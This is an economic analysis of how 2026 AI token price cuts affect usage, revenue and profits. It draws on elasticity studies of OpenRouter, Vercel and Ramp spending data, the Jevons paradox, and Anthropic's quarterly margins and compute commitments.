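The run rate takes about seven months to pass its old level. Revenue over the first twelve months is $10.8 billion instead of $12 billion, even though the cut raises revenue in the long run. An investor who saw only the first two quarters would conclude that demand was inelastic.

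If usage were also growing 10% a month for other reasons, revenue would return to its old level within three months, but it would still take seven months to reach what the company would have earned without the cut. Repeated cuts delay the recovery, because each one lowers the price of existing use before customers have finished responding to the last. OpenAI cut prices on its Sol line three times between 21 August and 29 September 2026.

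Revenue at Amazon's cloud business stalled in a similar way in 2014, after it cut the prices of its main computing and storage services. Amazon's "Other" segment, which consisted mostly of the cloud business, had revenue of $1.26 billion in the first quarter, 57.5% more than a year earlier. In the second quarter, the first at the new prices, the segment's revenue fell 3.1% from the first quarter and its yearly growth rate dropped by nearly half (AIwire, 2014). Mirandi (2014), an analyst at Technology Business Research, estimated that the cloud business alone had revenue of about $1 billion in the second quarter, the same as in the first.

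The rise of agents gives a rough idea of how long new uses of AI take to spread. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), agents' share of the platform's tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. This was very fast for a new way of working, but it took most of a year, and both better models and lower prices contributed.

### Market volume, market share and price

The revenue of one AI company depends on three things:

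revenue = tokens sold by all companies × the company's share of them × its effective price

Market size, market share and price can each change for their own reasons. Suppose the market triples in volume, a company's share drops from 40% to 30%, and its effective price falls 40%. Its revenue rises by 35% (3 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.35). With a constant price, revenue would have grown 125%, and with a constant share it would have grown 80%. The lower price therefore reduced revenue more than the lost share did, but an investor who knew only the 35% figure could not tell. The three factors also affect one another, since a company that had kept its price up might have lost more share.

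After Amazon's weak second quarter of 2014, investors wondered whether the cloud market was weakening, competitors were taking customers, or price cuts alone explained the results. Cloudpundit's *AWS 2Q14 and why the sky is not falling* (2014) argued that the price cuts were the cause, because usage was still growing enormously and Amazon was probably still gaining share.

A model can lose most of its share without any price change. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 62 of the most capable models sold on OpenRouter, week by week. A typical model lost half its share of the platform's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and price competition explained almost none of it. Total spending on the platform grew about twelvefold,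 so the median model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. OpenRouter's users switch models more readily than most companies do, so the decline is probably slower elsewhere. Even so, a company can miss a forecast because it released a weak model, which is a different problem from keeping its customers but earning less from them.

Price cuts can also win market share. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when OpenAI discounted two of its models, Terra and Luna, in the summer of 2026, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, which stayed at list price, rose only 1.1-fold. Most of the share Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. Rivals with similar products are the most likely to lose share. Lisk estimates that OpenRouter's users are about 15 times as responsive to price differences between two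 closed models, or between two open ones, as to differences between a closed model and an open one.

Because a single company can take customers from rivals, its own elasticity is higher than the market's. A price cut can therefore increase the revenue of the company that makes it but reduce the whole market's revenue if every company follows. Suppose four equal companies together sell 1,000 trillion tokens a month at $1 per million, and the market's volume responds to its average price with an elasticity of 0.8. The table follows one of the four companies, using invented market shares.

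| | Market tokens | Company's share | Company's price | Company's revenue | Market revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cuts | 1,000 trillion | 25% | $1.00 | $250 million | $1,000 million |
| Only this company halves its price | 1,260 trillion | 50% | $0.50 | $315 million | $945 million |
| All four halve their prices | 1,740 trillion | 25% | $0.50 | $218 million | $870 million |
| Only the other three halve theirs | 1,640 trillion | 8% | $1.00 | $131 million | $886 million |

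Whatever the others do, this company earns more by cutting. If they hold their prices, it earns $315 million instead of $250 million, and if they cut, it earns $218 million instead of $131 million. The same is true of the other three, so all four cut and each earns 13% less than if nobody had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a plausible explanation for the 2026 price war, in which OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly answered each other's cuts.

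If the market's price elasticity is above 1, the four companies could all cut prices and would all earn more revenue. That elasticity can't be inferred from one company's success with a discount.

### What the Jevons paradox claims

AI companies and investors often respond to worries about falling prices by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can raise its total use. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption soared after James Watt's steam engine did the same work with less coal. More efficient engines made steam power cheaper, so industry found many more uses for it.

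An engine that needs half the coal per unit of work raises total coal use only if customers buy more than twice as much work. If coal were the only cost, total coal use would rise whenever the elasticity of demand for the work was above 1. Engines and labour cost money too, so the price of the work falls by less than the coal saving. If coal is half of the cost, halving the coal needed lowers the price by only 25%, and demand doubles only if its elasticity is about 2.4.

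In AI, the work is the tokens, and the resource is the computing that produces them. People use the paradox to support three different claims:

| Claim | When it is true |
|---|---|
| Customers use more tokens | Whenever tokens sold rise at all |
| AI companies use more computing | Tokens grow faster than computing per token falls |
| Customers spend more money | Tokens grow faster than the price per token falls |

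Jevons's claim is the second. The third is the one that matters for revenue, and the two separate when prices and efficiency change at different speeds. Suppose customers buy 2.5 times as many tokens in each of these cases:

| | Computing per token | Price per token | Total computing | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price war | −50% | −65% | +25% | −12.5% |
| Companies keep part of the savings | −70% | −40% | −25% | +50% |

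A price cut raises revenue only if usage grows enough to more than make up for the lower price. If the price halves, for example, usage must more than double. The Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource as it becomes cheaper to use, can therefore hold while AI companies lose revenue. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that AI usage surged in 2026 while growth in spending slowed sharply, which fits the paradox but is still bad news for investors.

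Fortune (2026) quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calling rising AI spending "Jevons paradox in action". The article reported that the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. But the spending figure came from Silicon Data's index, which tracks the average price per token. The doubling probably shows that customers had moved to more expensive models, and it can't establish that total spending doubled.

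### Cloud computing and long-distance bandwidth

Cloud computing revenue grew as prices fell. In the second quarter of 2014, Amazon's customers used close to 90% more of its cloud services than a year before, after price cuts of 28–51%, according to Converge Digest's *Amazon Web Services Usage Growing at 90% YoY Rate* (2014). Mirandi estimated that revenue rose 48% over the same year. These figures imply that the average price fell about 22% (1.48 / 1.90 ≈ 0.78). Amazon's cloud business is now many times larger.

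Amazon's average price fell much more slowly than token prices have. If it had fallen 54%, as Silicon Data's index of token prices did between late May and October 2026, the same growth in usage would have left Amazon with 13% less revenue. Much of the growth in usage also came from businesses moving work from their own servers to rented ones, rather than from lower prices.

*Level (3) Communications in 2001* (Silverman and Huntsberger, 2001) describes a long-distance bandwidth company that had built a 16,000-mile fibre network across the United States. Around 2000, Level 3 planned to cut its prices by about 50% a year and expected this to triple demand. Halving prices while tripling traffic would have raised revenue by 50% a year.

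In the late 1990s, companies that owned fibre networks predicted that internet traffic would double every three to four months, or grow 8- to 16-fold a year. Other analysts expected it to double every 12 to 16 months. By 2001, analysts were forecasting growth of only 60–70% for the year. The case study attributes part of the gap between forecasts to carriers' wish to please Wall Street with stories of "hypergrowth".

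| | Price | Volume | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud, year to mid-2014 | −22% | +90% | +48% |
| Level 3's plan, per year | −50% | +200% | +50% |
| Level 3's price cuts with 2001's forecast traffic growth | −50% | +60–70% | −15–20% |

Level 3 later acknowledged that prices were falling faster than demand for its bandwidth was growing. Share values fell by more than $2 trillion after the industry's boom, according to *Jevons or DWDM?* (divergentcompute, 2026).

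Bandwidth prices fell so far partly because capacity had grown much faster than demand. By 2000, a single fibre strand could in principle carry 1.6 terabits per second and worldwide demand was about 5.4, so four strands of a typical 96-strand cable could have carried all of it. This comparison exaggerates the surplus, because real traffic ran over thousands of separate routes and equipping a single channel cost $90–100 million. But once a channel was running, carrying one more call cost almost nothing apart from the fees paid to local phone companies, so each network could gain by selling spare capacity at nearly any price.

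AI companies aren't in that position yet. Every token takes up time on a chip, and chips are scarce. According to Tunguz, rents at specialist cloud companies for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, rose 48% over the past year. This scarcity limits how far token prices can fall for now. The limit would weaken if the data centers now under construction opened and token use grew more slowly than their owners planned for.

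## Do customers buy enough extra tokens to make up for lower prices?

In the short run, customers probably buy just enough extra tokens to keep their total spending level, or slightly fewer. Measured price elasticities run from about 0.8 to 1.9, and a seller with no other source of growth needs at least 1 to keep its revenue from falling when prices fall. The higher figures come from cases where customers could easily switch from a similar product, so part of the seller's gain came from other sellers. Since August 2026, spending by American businesses has been consistent with an elasticity of about 1 or less. Nobody has measured the long-run response, which could well be higher.

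### Estimates from OpenRouter's prices

Plotting tokens sold against price gives a misleading estimate of price elasticity, because better models cost more and also attract more customers. A strong, expensive model may outsell a weak, cheap one, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, got around this by comparing companies that sell the same model. Several hosts offer access to each popular open-weight model on OpenRouter, often at different prices. The researchers collected each host's daily tokens and prices, 32,539 observations in all, and tested whether a host sold more when it was cheaper than others offering the same model on the same day. They also adjusted for speed, delay and the length of text each host accepts. The estimate depends heavily on what they held constant:

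| Held constant | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Date and model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Model on each date, and lasting differences between hosts | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first row mixes good and bad models, so it understates how much price matters. The last row is the researchers' preferred estimate. At an elasticity of 1.11, a host that halves its price takes in about 8% more revenue. Based on the standard error, the likely range is roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the study doesn't establish that elasticity is above 1 even for a single host.

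The bigger problem is that this elasticity is for a single host, which can win customers from other hosts of the same model. Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller, and they take their result as evidence against a short-run Jevons paradox. OpenRouter's software also picks the host for many requests, partly on price, so some of the response comes from automatic routing rather than customers' decisions. Closed models did not contribute to the estimate because their hosts all charge nearly the same price. The study used Microsoft Azure data on individual firms only for other questions.

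The working paper called its elasticities preliminary. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, doesn't mention them.

Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, included closed models, but list prices hardly moved. Changes in a model's own price over time made up only 0.02% of the variation in the data. Lisk therefore sorted each company's models into flagship, balanced and value groups and used the average price customers paid in each group. That average changes as new models arrive and customers switch between models in the group. Using 20 groups over 27 weeks ending in February 2026, Lisk estimated an elasticity of 0.78.

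An elasticity of 0.78 means that a price cut reduces revenue. Lisk suggests that AI companies may accept this to win developers, who will find it hard to switch once they have built software around a model. But the estimate may be too low. When customers move to a cheaper model in the same group, the group's average price falls and its token count doesn't change, which looks like a price cut that didn't increase usage.

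The figure also depends on a guess about the size of the market. The method needs to know how many tokens customers buy outside the observed products, and OpenRouter's data can't provide that. Lisk assumed a total market twice the size of the observed one, then tried other sizes:

| Assumed market, relative to observed tokens | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.10 |
| 2 times (main estimate) | 0.78 |
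| 2.5 times | 1.21, with unstable results |
| 3 times | none, because the model breaks down |

Lisk calls the level of price sensitivity suggestive rather than definitive, which seems right. Weekly tokens in the sample tripled, from 3.2 trillion to 9.9 trillion, and the same assumption means the method treats the whole market as having tripled too. It therefore can't detect whether lower prices caused any of that growth, which is what investors most want to know.

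*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses records of individual requests on OpenRouter, totaling more than 100 trillion tokens, which are more detailed than Lisk's weekly totals. It compares usage with the effective cost of models after caching and finds only weak sensitivity to price overall. However, the data are observational, and the comparison has the same flaw as the first row of Demirer's table, where the elasticity doubled once the researchers compared like with like. The result is therefore a poor guide to how usage changes when the price of a given model falls.

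### The GPT-5.6 discounts

The closest thing to an experiment took place on OpenRouter in summer 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Terra, Luna and Sol there on 9 July. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter customers could buy Terra and Luna at half price, while Sol stayed at its list price. OpenAI also cut Terra's and Luna's list prices on 30 July, so for the rest of the discount period Luna cost 10% of its launch price and Terra 40%.

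OpenRouter published the change in average daily tokens compared with the weeks before the discount. The implied elasticity is:

elasticity = log(tokens after ÷ tokens before) / log(price before ÷ price after)

| | Price (launch = 1) | Tokens (before = 1) | Spending (before = 1) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 0.40 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Luna | 0.10 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Allowing for the first three days, when both models were only half price, raises the elasticities to about 2.0 and 1.3. If Terra and Luna would otherwise have grown by 11%, as Sol did, the figures in the table fall to 1.8 and 1.1. By all of these estimates, customers spent more on both models after the price fell.

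Where the extra tokens came from is much less clear. Terra and Luna went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter. Competitors' share fell by 5.3 percentage points and that of OpenAI's other models by 1.9, so OpenRouter concluded that about three quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI. But shares always add up to 100%. If one model gains share, the others must lose it, even if they sell exactly as many tokens as before. Two invented cases with the same shares show the problem:

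| | Discounted models | All other models | Total | Discounted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 99 | 100 | 1% |
| After, if all the extra use is new | 9 | 99 | 108 | 8.3% |
| After, if rivals lose all of it | 8.3 | 91.7 | 100 | 8.3% |

The change in total tokens would show whether the discount created new use, and OpenRouter's figures allow a rough estimate of it. OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, a factor of 1.75. If "nearly doubled" means 1.9 to 2 times, the platform's total rose by roughly 9–15%. Lisk's data show OpenRouter growing about 4.4% a week over the previous winter, or 12% over the 19 days between the midpoints of the two periods. Ordinary growth could therefore account for the whole increase, and the discount may have created very little new use. This is only a rough check, since the platform's growth rate may have changed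 by the summer. OpenRouter also reports that Anthropic's tokens declined, while most other large developers' tokens rose.

Some of the extra use may have come from OpenAI's direct customers, who could get Luna for half the price by switching to OpenRouter. Their tokens would count as growth on OpenRouter, although OpenAI was selling the same tokens for less.

Usage after the discount is also hard to interpret. On 15 August the price of both models doubled for OpenRouter's customers, yet average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. A better explanation than the higher price itself is that some large customers tried the models while they were cheap and then moved more work to them. Only 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the discount kept using either afterwards, so those who stayed must have been much larger than average.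 If they would have tried the models anyway, the discount only brought that revenue forward.

### What businesses spend

Spending data cover more of the market and avoid the problem of discounts on single models, but they don't separate the effect of price from everything else that changed. The July 2026 figures from Vercel's gateway are the most encouraging for AI companies, because tokens rose 59% and spending rose 37% while the average price fell 13.6%. If lower prices caused all the growth in tokens, the elasticity would be 3.2, far above any of the controlled estimates. An elasticity of 0.8 fits the data equally well if usage would have grown 41% that month at constant prices.

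The fall in Vercel's average price may also be partly a result of the extra tokens rather than their cause. This could happen even if no seller changed its price in July. If customers kept all their existing work and added 59% more tokens at an average of 63% of the old price, the average price would fall 13.6% and spending would rise 37%, as Vercel reported. Developers who give routine jobs to cheap models produce this pattern without responding to any price cut.

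Vercel's average price fell by another 23.2% in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*), so customers needed to buy 30% more tokens to keep spending level. Open-weight models handled 56% of that month's tokens but received 14% of estimated spending (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*). A token from a closed model therefore cost about eight times as much, on average, as one from an open-weight model. Vercel's growth is limited evidence of growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, because spending on its gateway can rise while a larger share goes to other companies.

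Ramp's data on American businesses are less encouraging, though they start with rapid growth. Average monthly token spending rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. The price its customers paid per token fell by about 54% in the year to March 2026, so they must have been buying nearly 30 times as many tokens, far more than the 2.2 times needed to offset the lower price.

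Phillips reported that token spending by Ramp's customers was flat in August and September, although they used more tokens. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Phillips that this had not happened before. In October, AI spending rose 1.65% to a new peak, with token spending up 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, according to Kharazian. Meanwhile, the average token price had fallen 21% in a month. If the price drop and the spending increase cover the same month, customers bought nearly 30% more tokens for almost the same money.

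October's small increase may be due more to extra working time than to higher demand. Stevens and Kharazian (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that businesses' token use holds steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, as their other card spending does. October 2026 had 22 weekdays, while September had 21, excluding Labor Day. Spending rose 1.65% while the number of working days rose nearly 5%, so spending per working day fell by about 3%.

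### The heaviest users

The top 1% of spenders on Ramp provide about 80% of the business revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn there, so their response to lower prices matters most. Most are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-service companies. They cut back the most in August, when their median monthly spending per employee fell 9.7%, from $7,976 to $7,205, according to Ramp's September letter.

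By October the pattern had reversed. Kharazian put the top group's median at $10,200 per employee, up 9% in a month, while the top 10% of firms stayed roughly flat at $801 and the median firm rose 6% to $16.32. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, because a 9% rise to $10,200 implies about $9,400 in September, 30% above the August figure, even though total token spending was flat that month. Ramp had already raised its July figure after late transactions arrived and warned that the August figure could change too. The August drop is therefore weak evidence that the heaviest users are cutting back, and later revisions may have erased much of it.

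Spending by department is a better sign of a slowdown. Engineering teams, which run coding agents and accounted for most of the earlier boom, make up 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Kharazian reports that their spending has fallen from its summer highs while their usage has risen.

This is probably partly because AI has become a large item in their budgets. The median firm in the top group spends $10,200 a month on AI for each employee, or about $122,000 a year, which is about as much as a professional salary. According to Ramp, Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its president, Andrew Macdonald, found it hard to link the growth in Claude spending to more value for customers. Companies that respond by setting a fixed AI budget, like the bank in Dubach's example, have an elasticity of exactly 1.

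### Why the results differ

Developers on OpenRouter and Vercel choose between many models every day, so one discount can shift a lot of usage. Most companies don't switch between models this often. In Azure data ending in mid-2025, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others put over 90% of their use into one. Few of these firms would have shifted their usage quickly when a rival supplier cut its price. The discount test therefore overstates how much the average company would respond.

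Ramp's data has the opposite weakness, since it probably misses some of the fastest-growing customers. Ramp's clients are American, and its figures for Anthropic may leave out companies that buy Claude through Amazon or Google. Anthropic's run rate rose about 23% between the end of July and the end of October, from $65 billion to Sacra's estimate of $80 billion, while Ramp's customers barely increased their spending on Anthropic. If Anthropic's prices fell as fast elsewhere as they did on Ramp, Anthropic sold nearly 90% more tokens. That fits an elasticity of 1.5 if underlying demand didn't grow, or 0.8 if it grew by about a third.

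The estimates also cover very different lengths of time. Demirer's estimate uses daily price differences, and the discount test lasted 19 days. That is enough time for customers to change a setting but too little to build new software, so lower prices should have a larger effect in the long run. The journal version of Demirer's paper, quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*, describes the applications that turn models into usable products as still in their infancy outside a few industries.

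Customer service is an early example of such an application. Customer service and support teams' share of the spending Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. That growth offset the decline in engineering, which is one reason total spending stayed level. Kharazian doubts that customer service alone can bring OpenAI and Anthropic very large gains, because cheap, fast models suit this work better than expensive ones.

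Better models arrive while prices are falling, and they increase usage for reasons that have little to do with price. On OpenRouter, the average price that customers paid stayed fairly steady during 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens before cache discounts. Token use still grew rapidly, so much of that growth can't have been a response to a lower average price. Over the same year, the median quality score of the models that customers used rose from 0.30 to 0.44, on an index where the best model scored just over 0.7. The journal version, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, concludes that firms were spending their savings on more capable models.

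It is hard to tell how much any single model contributed. Demirer and colleagues found no unusual jump in total tokens on OpenRouter around major launches, except when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. Customers don't always move to the best model. In its first month, Anthropic's Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars. Ramp took this as a sign that businesses had reached the most they would pay for performance, but that now looks too strong because frontier models' share of spending on Ramp rose from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October.

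Holidays account for part of Ramp's weak summer. Ramp noted that many engineers take time off in August and that it had seen similar dips in November and December. But holidays reduce both token use and spending. Ramp's customers used more tokens in August while spending the same, so lower prices must explain the difference. Spending was also flat in September, which has no long holiday. Spending may well dip again in November and December 2026 for seasonal reasons, so it will be hard to tell before early 2027 whether customers are responding to the latest price cuts.

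### The elasticity that the evidence supports

The best available test of the whole market's response is to compare July with October on Ramp, because both months had 22 working days after allowing for the Independence Day holiday. Spending was flat for two months and then rose 1.65%. The price per million tokens fell from roughly 97 cents at the start of August to 63 cents in October, or 35%. Customers must therefore have bought about 57% more tokens. The elasticity depends on how much usage would have changed at constant prices:

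| Change in tokens over three months at constant prices | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|
| −10% | 1.3 |
| None | 1.0 |
| +10% | 0.8 |
| +20% | 0.6 |
| +50% | 0.1 |

Companies were capping budgets and steering staff away from expensive models, which fits the top row. But more companies were also adopting AI and the models were improving, which fits the lower rows. Growth was probably the stronger force, since OpenAI and Anthropic both released better models in September and the share of businesses on Ramp that pay for AI rose by a percentage point in October, to 56.8%. But growth of 50% in three months looks implausible for customers whose spending had stopped rising.

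This suggests a short-run elasticity of about 0.6 to 1 for the whole market. The lower part of that range is less certain because it is based only on Ramp's customers, and Ramp often revises its price and spending figures. Lisk's main estimate of 0.78 is within the range, although it measures something slightly different. Demirer's 1.11 should be higher than the market's elasticity because customers can switch hosts more easily than they can find new uses for AI. The 1.1 to 1.9 estimated from the discounts is closer to what OpenAI or Anthropic can expect when it cuts prices and its rivals don't.

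Whether the elasticity is 0.6 or 1 matters a lot when prices fall quickly. If the market price halves, usage has to grow by 32% for reasons other than price to keep revenue level at an elasticity of 0.6, by 15% at 0.8, and not at all at 1. If the long-run elasticity is 1.2, revenue would stay level even if usage would otherwise have shrunk by 13%. The 2025 boom doesn't show that the elasticity is that high, because usage was growing so fast for other reasons that almost any elasticity fits the data.

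## Do lower prices cut profits as well as revenue?

Lower prices usually cut profits by more than revenue, unless the cost of serving a token falls as fast as its price. Customers may buy enough extra tokens after a price cut to bring revenue back to its old level, but the company needs more chips to serve the extra tokens. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 47%, yet it went from an operating profit to an operating loss. Price cuts contributed, but chips rented at short notice probably cost Anthropic more.

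### Price cuts with and without lower costs

Gross profit is the money left after the direct cost of serving customers, and gross margin is that money as a share of revenue. Suppose a company sells 500 trillion tokens a month at $2.00 per million, and each million costs $0.80 to serve. It cuts the price by 30%. Customers have an elasticity of 1, so they buy 43% more tokens and revenue stays at $1 billion. Profit then depends on what happened to the cost:

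| | Before | Cost also falls 30% | Cost stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2.00 | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.80 | $0.56 | $0.80 |
| Tokens sold | 500 trillion | 714 trillion | 714 trillion |
| Revenue | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Cost of serving | $400 million | $400 million | $571 million |
| Gross profit | $600 million | $600 million | $429 million |
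| Gross margin | 60% | 60% | 43% |

A company that made its software more efficient and passed the saving on to customers would be in the middle column. OpenAI's engineering work on GPT-5.6, for example, cut the cost of serving tokens by up to 30%. A company that had to match a rival's price would be in the last column, with 29% less gross profit. Investors couldn't tell the two apart from revenue alone.

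Even a company that keeps its 60% margin must sell more tokens when prices fall to earn the same profit. If it had sold the same 500 trillion tokens at the lower price, its profit would have been 60% of $700 million, or $420 million.

When the cost doesn't fall, the number of tokens needed to keep gross profit level is much higher than the number needed to keep revenue level. If m is the old gross margin and d is the price cut:

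break-even growth in tokens for gross profit = m / (m − d)

| Price cut, cost unchanged | Tokens needed to keep revenue | Tokens needed to keep gross profit, 60% margin | Tokens needed to keep gross profit, 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 30% | 1.43 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 48% | 1.92 times | 5 times | impossible, as the price is below cost |

A 30% price cut doubles the number of tokens sold only if the elasticity of demand is about 1.9. That matches the best result from OpenRouter's summer discounts, when OpenAI could take customers from other companies. Across the whole market, the short-run elasticity is probably 0.6 to 1, so a price cut without any cost saving reduces gross profit.

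Companies with idle chips are an exception. They have already paid for the chips, so extra tokens cost them almost nothing, and any price cut that raises revenue also raises profit. In 2026 Anthropic instead had a shortage of chips.

### Token prices fell while chip rents rose

Using data from Silicon Data and Ramp, Phillips reported in late November that token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose. The effective price on Ramp fell 48% between late February and October. According to Tunguz, GPU rents at specialist cloud companies rose 48% over the past year.

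Rising rents don't necessarily make tokens more expensive to serve, because the cost of a token also depends on how many tokens a chip produces:

cost per token = rent per chip-hour / tokens per chip-hour

Suppose a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and produces 10 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost 25 cents. If the rent rises 48%, to $3.70, the cost rises to 37 cents. If better software and a smaller model also let the chip produce 30 million tokens an hour, the cost falls to about 12 cents, about half the original 25 cents.

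Phillips concludes that the industry is losing money on its basic costs and that the losses are growing. The two price trends alone can't establish that, because they leave out how many tokens each chip produces. For the cost of a token to fall 48% while rents rose 48%, each chip would have had to produce about 2.8 times as many tokens (1.48 / 0.52). This figure is rough because the two changes cover different periods. A 30% saving like OpenAI's would only about cancel the higher rent (1.48 × 0.70 ≈ 1.04), leaving nothing to pay for a price cut.

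The remaining savings would have to come mostly from newer chips and from smaller models that do the work of larger ones. A customer who moves to a small model costs less to serve, so margins probably shrink most on large models whose prices fell because of competition.

Higher rents also affect companies unevenly. A company that signed a long contract two years ago still pays the agreed price, while one that underestimated demand has to rent the extra capacity it needs at today's rates.

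### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic reports its "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by spending on computing and infrastructure. In the last quarter of 2025, its revenue was less than 70 cents for each dollar of that spending, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The ratio then rose steeply, but fell back in the third quarter of 2026. In this table, the first-quarter computing cost is the nine-month total minus the costs for the other two quarters.

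| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's computing bill rose by 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by 80 cents between the second and third.

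According to Rijo, Anthropic gave two main reasons for the $567 million operating loss. It spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing bill, on short-term contracts, which currently cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. It also booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, which are unrelated to tokens, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

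The adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the charitable charges and stock-based pay, is therefore a better measure of the squeeze on profits. It fell from 19% to 15%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

We estimate that token price cuts explain about a sixth of the fall in the ratio from 2.08 to 1.72. Anthropic put the revenue it lost to price cuts between the two quarters at about $600 million. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have been $17.6 billion and the ratio 1.78. If Anthropic had no short-term contracts in the second quarter, a premium of about 40% on the $5.0 billion would explain the rest of the fall.

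This probably understates the effect of lower prices. The $600 million covers new model versions and contractual discounts but not customers who moved to cheaper models. Lower prices also encouraged some of the extra usage that led Anthropic to look for chips at short notice. And Opus 5.5, which has lower prices, was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter, so the fourth quarter will be the first to include its price cut in full.

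The accuracy of forecasts of Anthropic's profit also depended on which costs people counted. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in July that Anthropic would make a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. That was over $1.5 billion too high compared with the reported operating loss, but about right compared with the $1.4 billion profit before donation charges.

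### What the reported margins measure

It's tempting to read a gross margin off the compute-efficiency ratio. At 1.72, computing takes 58% of revenue and leaves 42%. But Sacra points out that the ratio includes spending beyond serving customers. AI companies also use chips to train new models and run experiments, and those costs don't rise when a customer sends another request. The gross margin depends on how much of the $9.9 billion went on serving customers, which the ratio doesn't reveal:

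| Share of computing used to serve customers | Cost of serving | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9.9 billion | 42% |
| 60% | $5.9 billion | 65% |
| 40% | $3.9 billion | 77% |
| 26% | $2.5 billion | 85% |

These margins count only computing. Customer support and other direct costs would lower them a little.

The margins quoted for Anthropic vary about as widely as the figures in this table. Rolfes's base forecast in June assumed a gross margin of 40–50%. The prospectus figures for the second quarter give 52%, even after subtracting all training costs. The highest is the 85% in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, published in The Information after the filing. That margin must leave out most of Anthropic's computing costs, presumably including training, because total computing costs were about half of revenue even in its best quarter.

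The margin on serving alone is the right figure for deciding whether to sell another token. Investors also need to know whether the profit from serving pays for the next model, since a company that stopped training would soon lose its customers. A company can therefore earn an 85% margin on serving and still make an operating loss.

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices in the price war are below the cost of serving the models, and that private lenders cover the difference. That may be true of some cheap models, but Anthropic's overall results don't fit that claim. PitchBook's $3.5 trillion figure is for the whole private-credit market, and only part of that money goes to AI.

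### Compute commitments

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years, whatever sales turn out to be. Anthropic's commitments came to about $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Sacra gives the dates on which the payments fall due:

| Period | Payments due |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
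| October 2027 to the end of 2030 | $377.7 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion |

The first year's payments are slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Payments average about $116 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. If Anthropic keeps earning $1.72 for each dollar it spends on computing, it will need about $200 billion of revenue a year in that period. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) also concludes that yearly revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars.

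The payments stay the same if token prices fall. Suppose Anthropic expects to sell 200 quadrillion tokens a year at $1 per million and owes $116 billion for computing:

| Price per million tokens | Revenue | Left after computing |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $200 billion | $84 billion |
| $0.75 | $150 billion | $34 billion |
| $0.58 | $116 billion | nothing |

If token prices are 25% lower than expected, Anthropic loses 60% of the money that was going to pay for staff, taxes and profit. The contracts fix the amount of computing but not the number of tokens it produces, so Anthropic could make up the loss by getting a third more tokens out of the same chips and finding customers for them.

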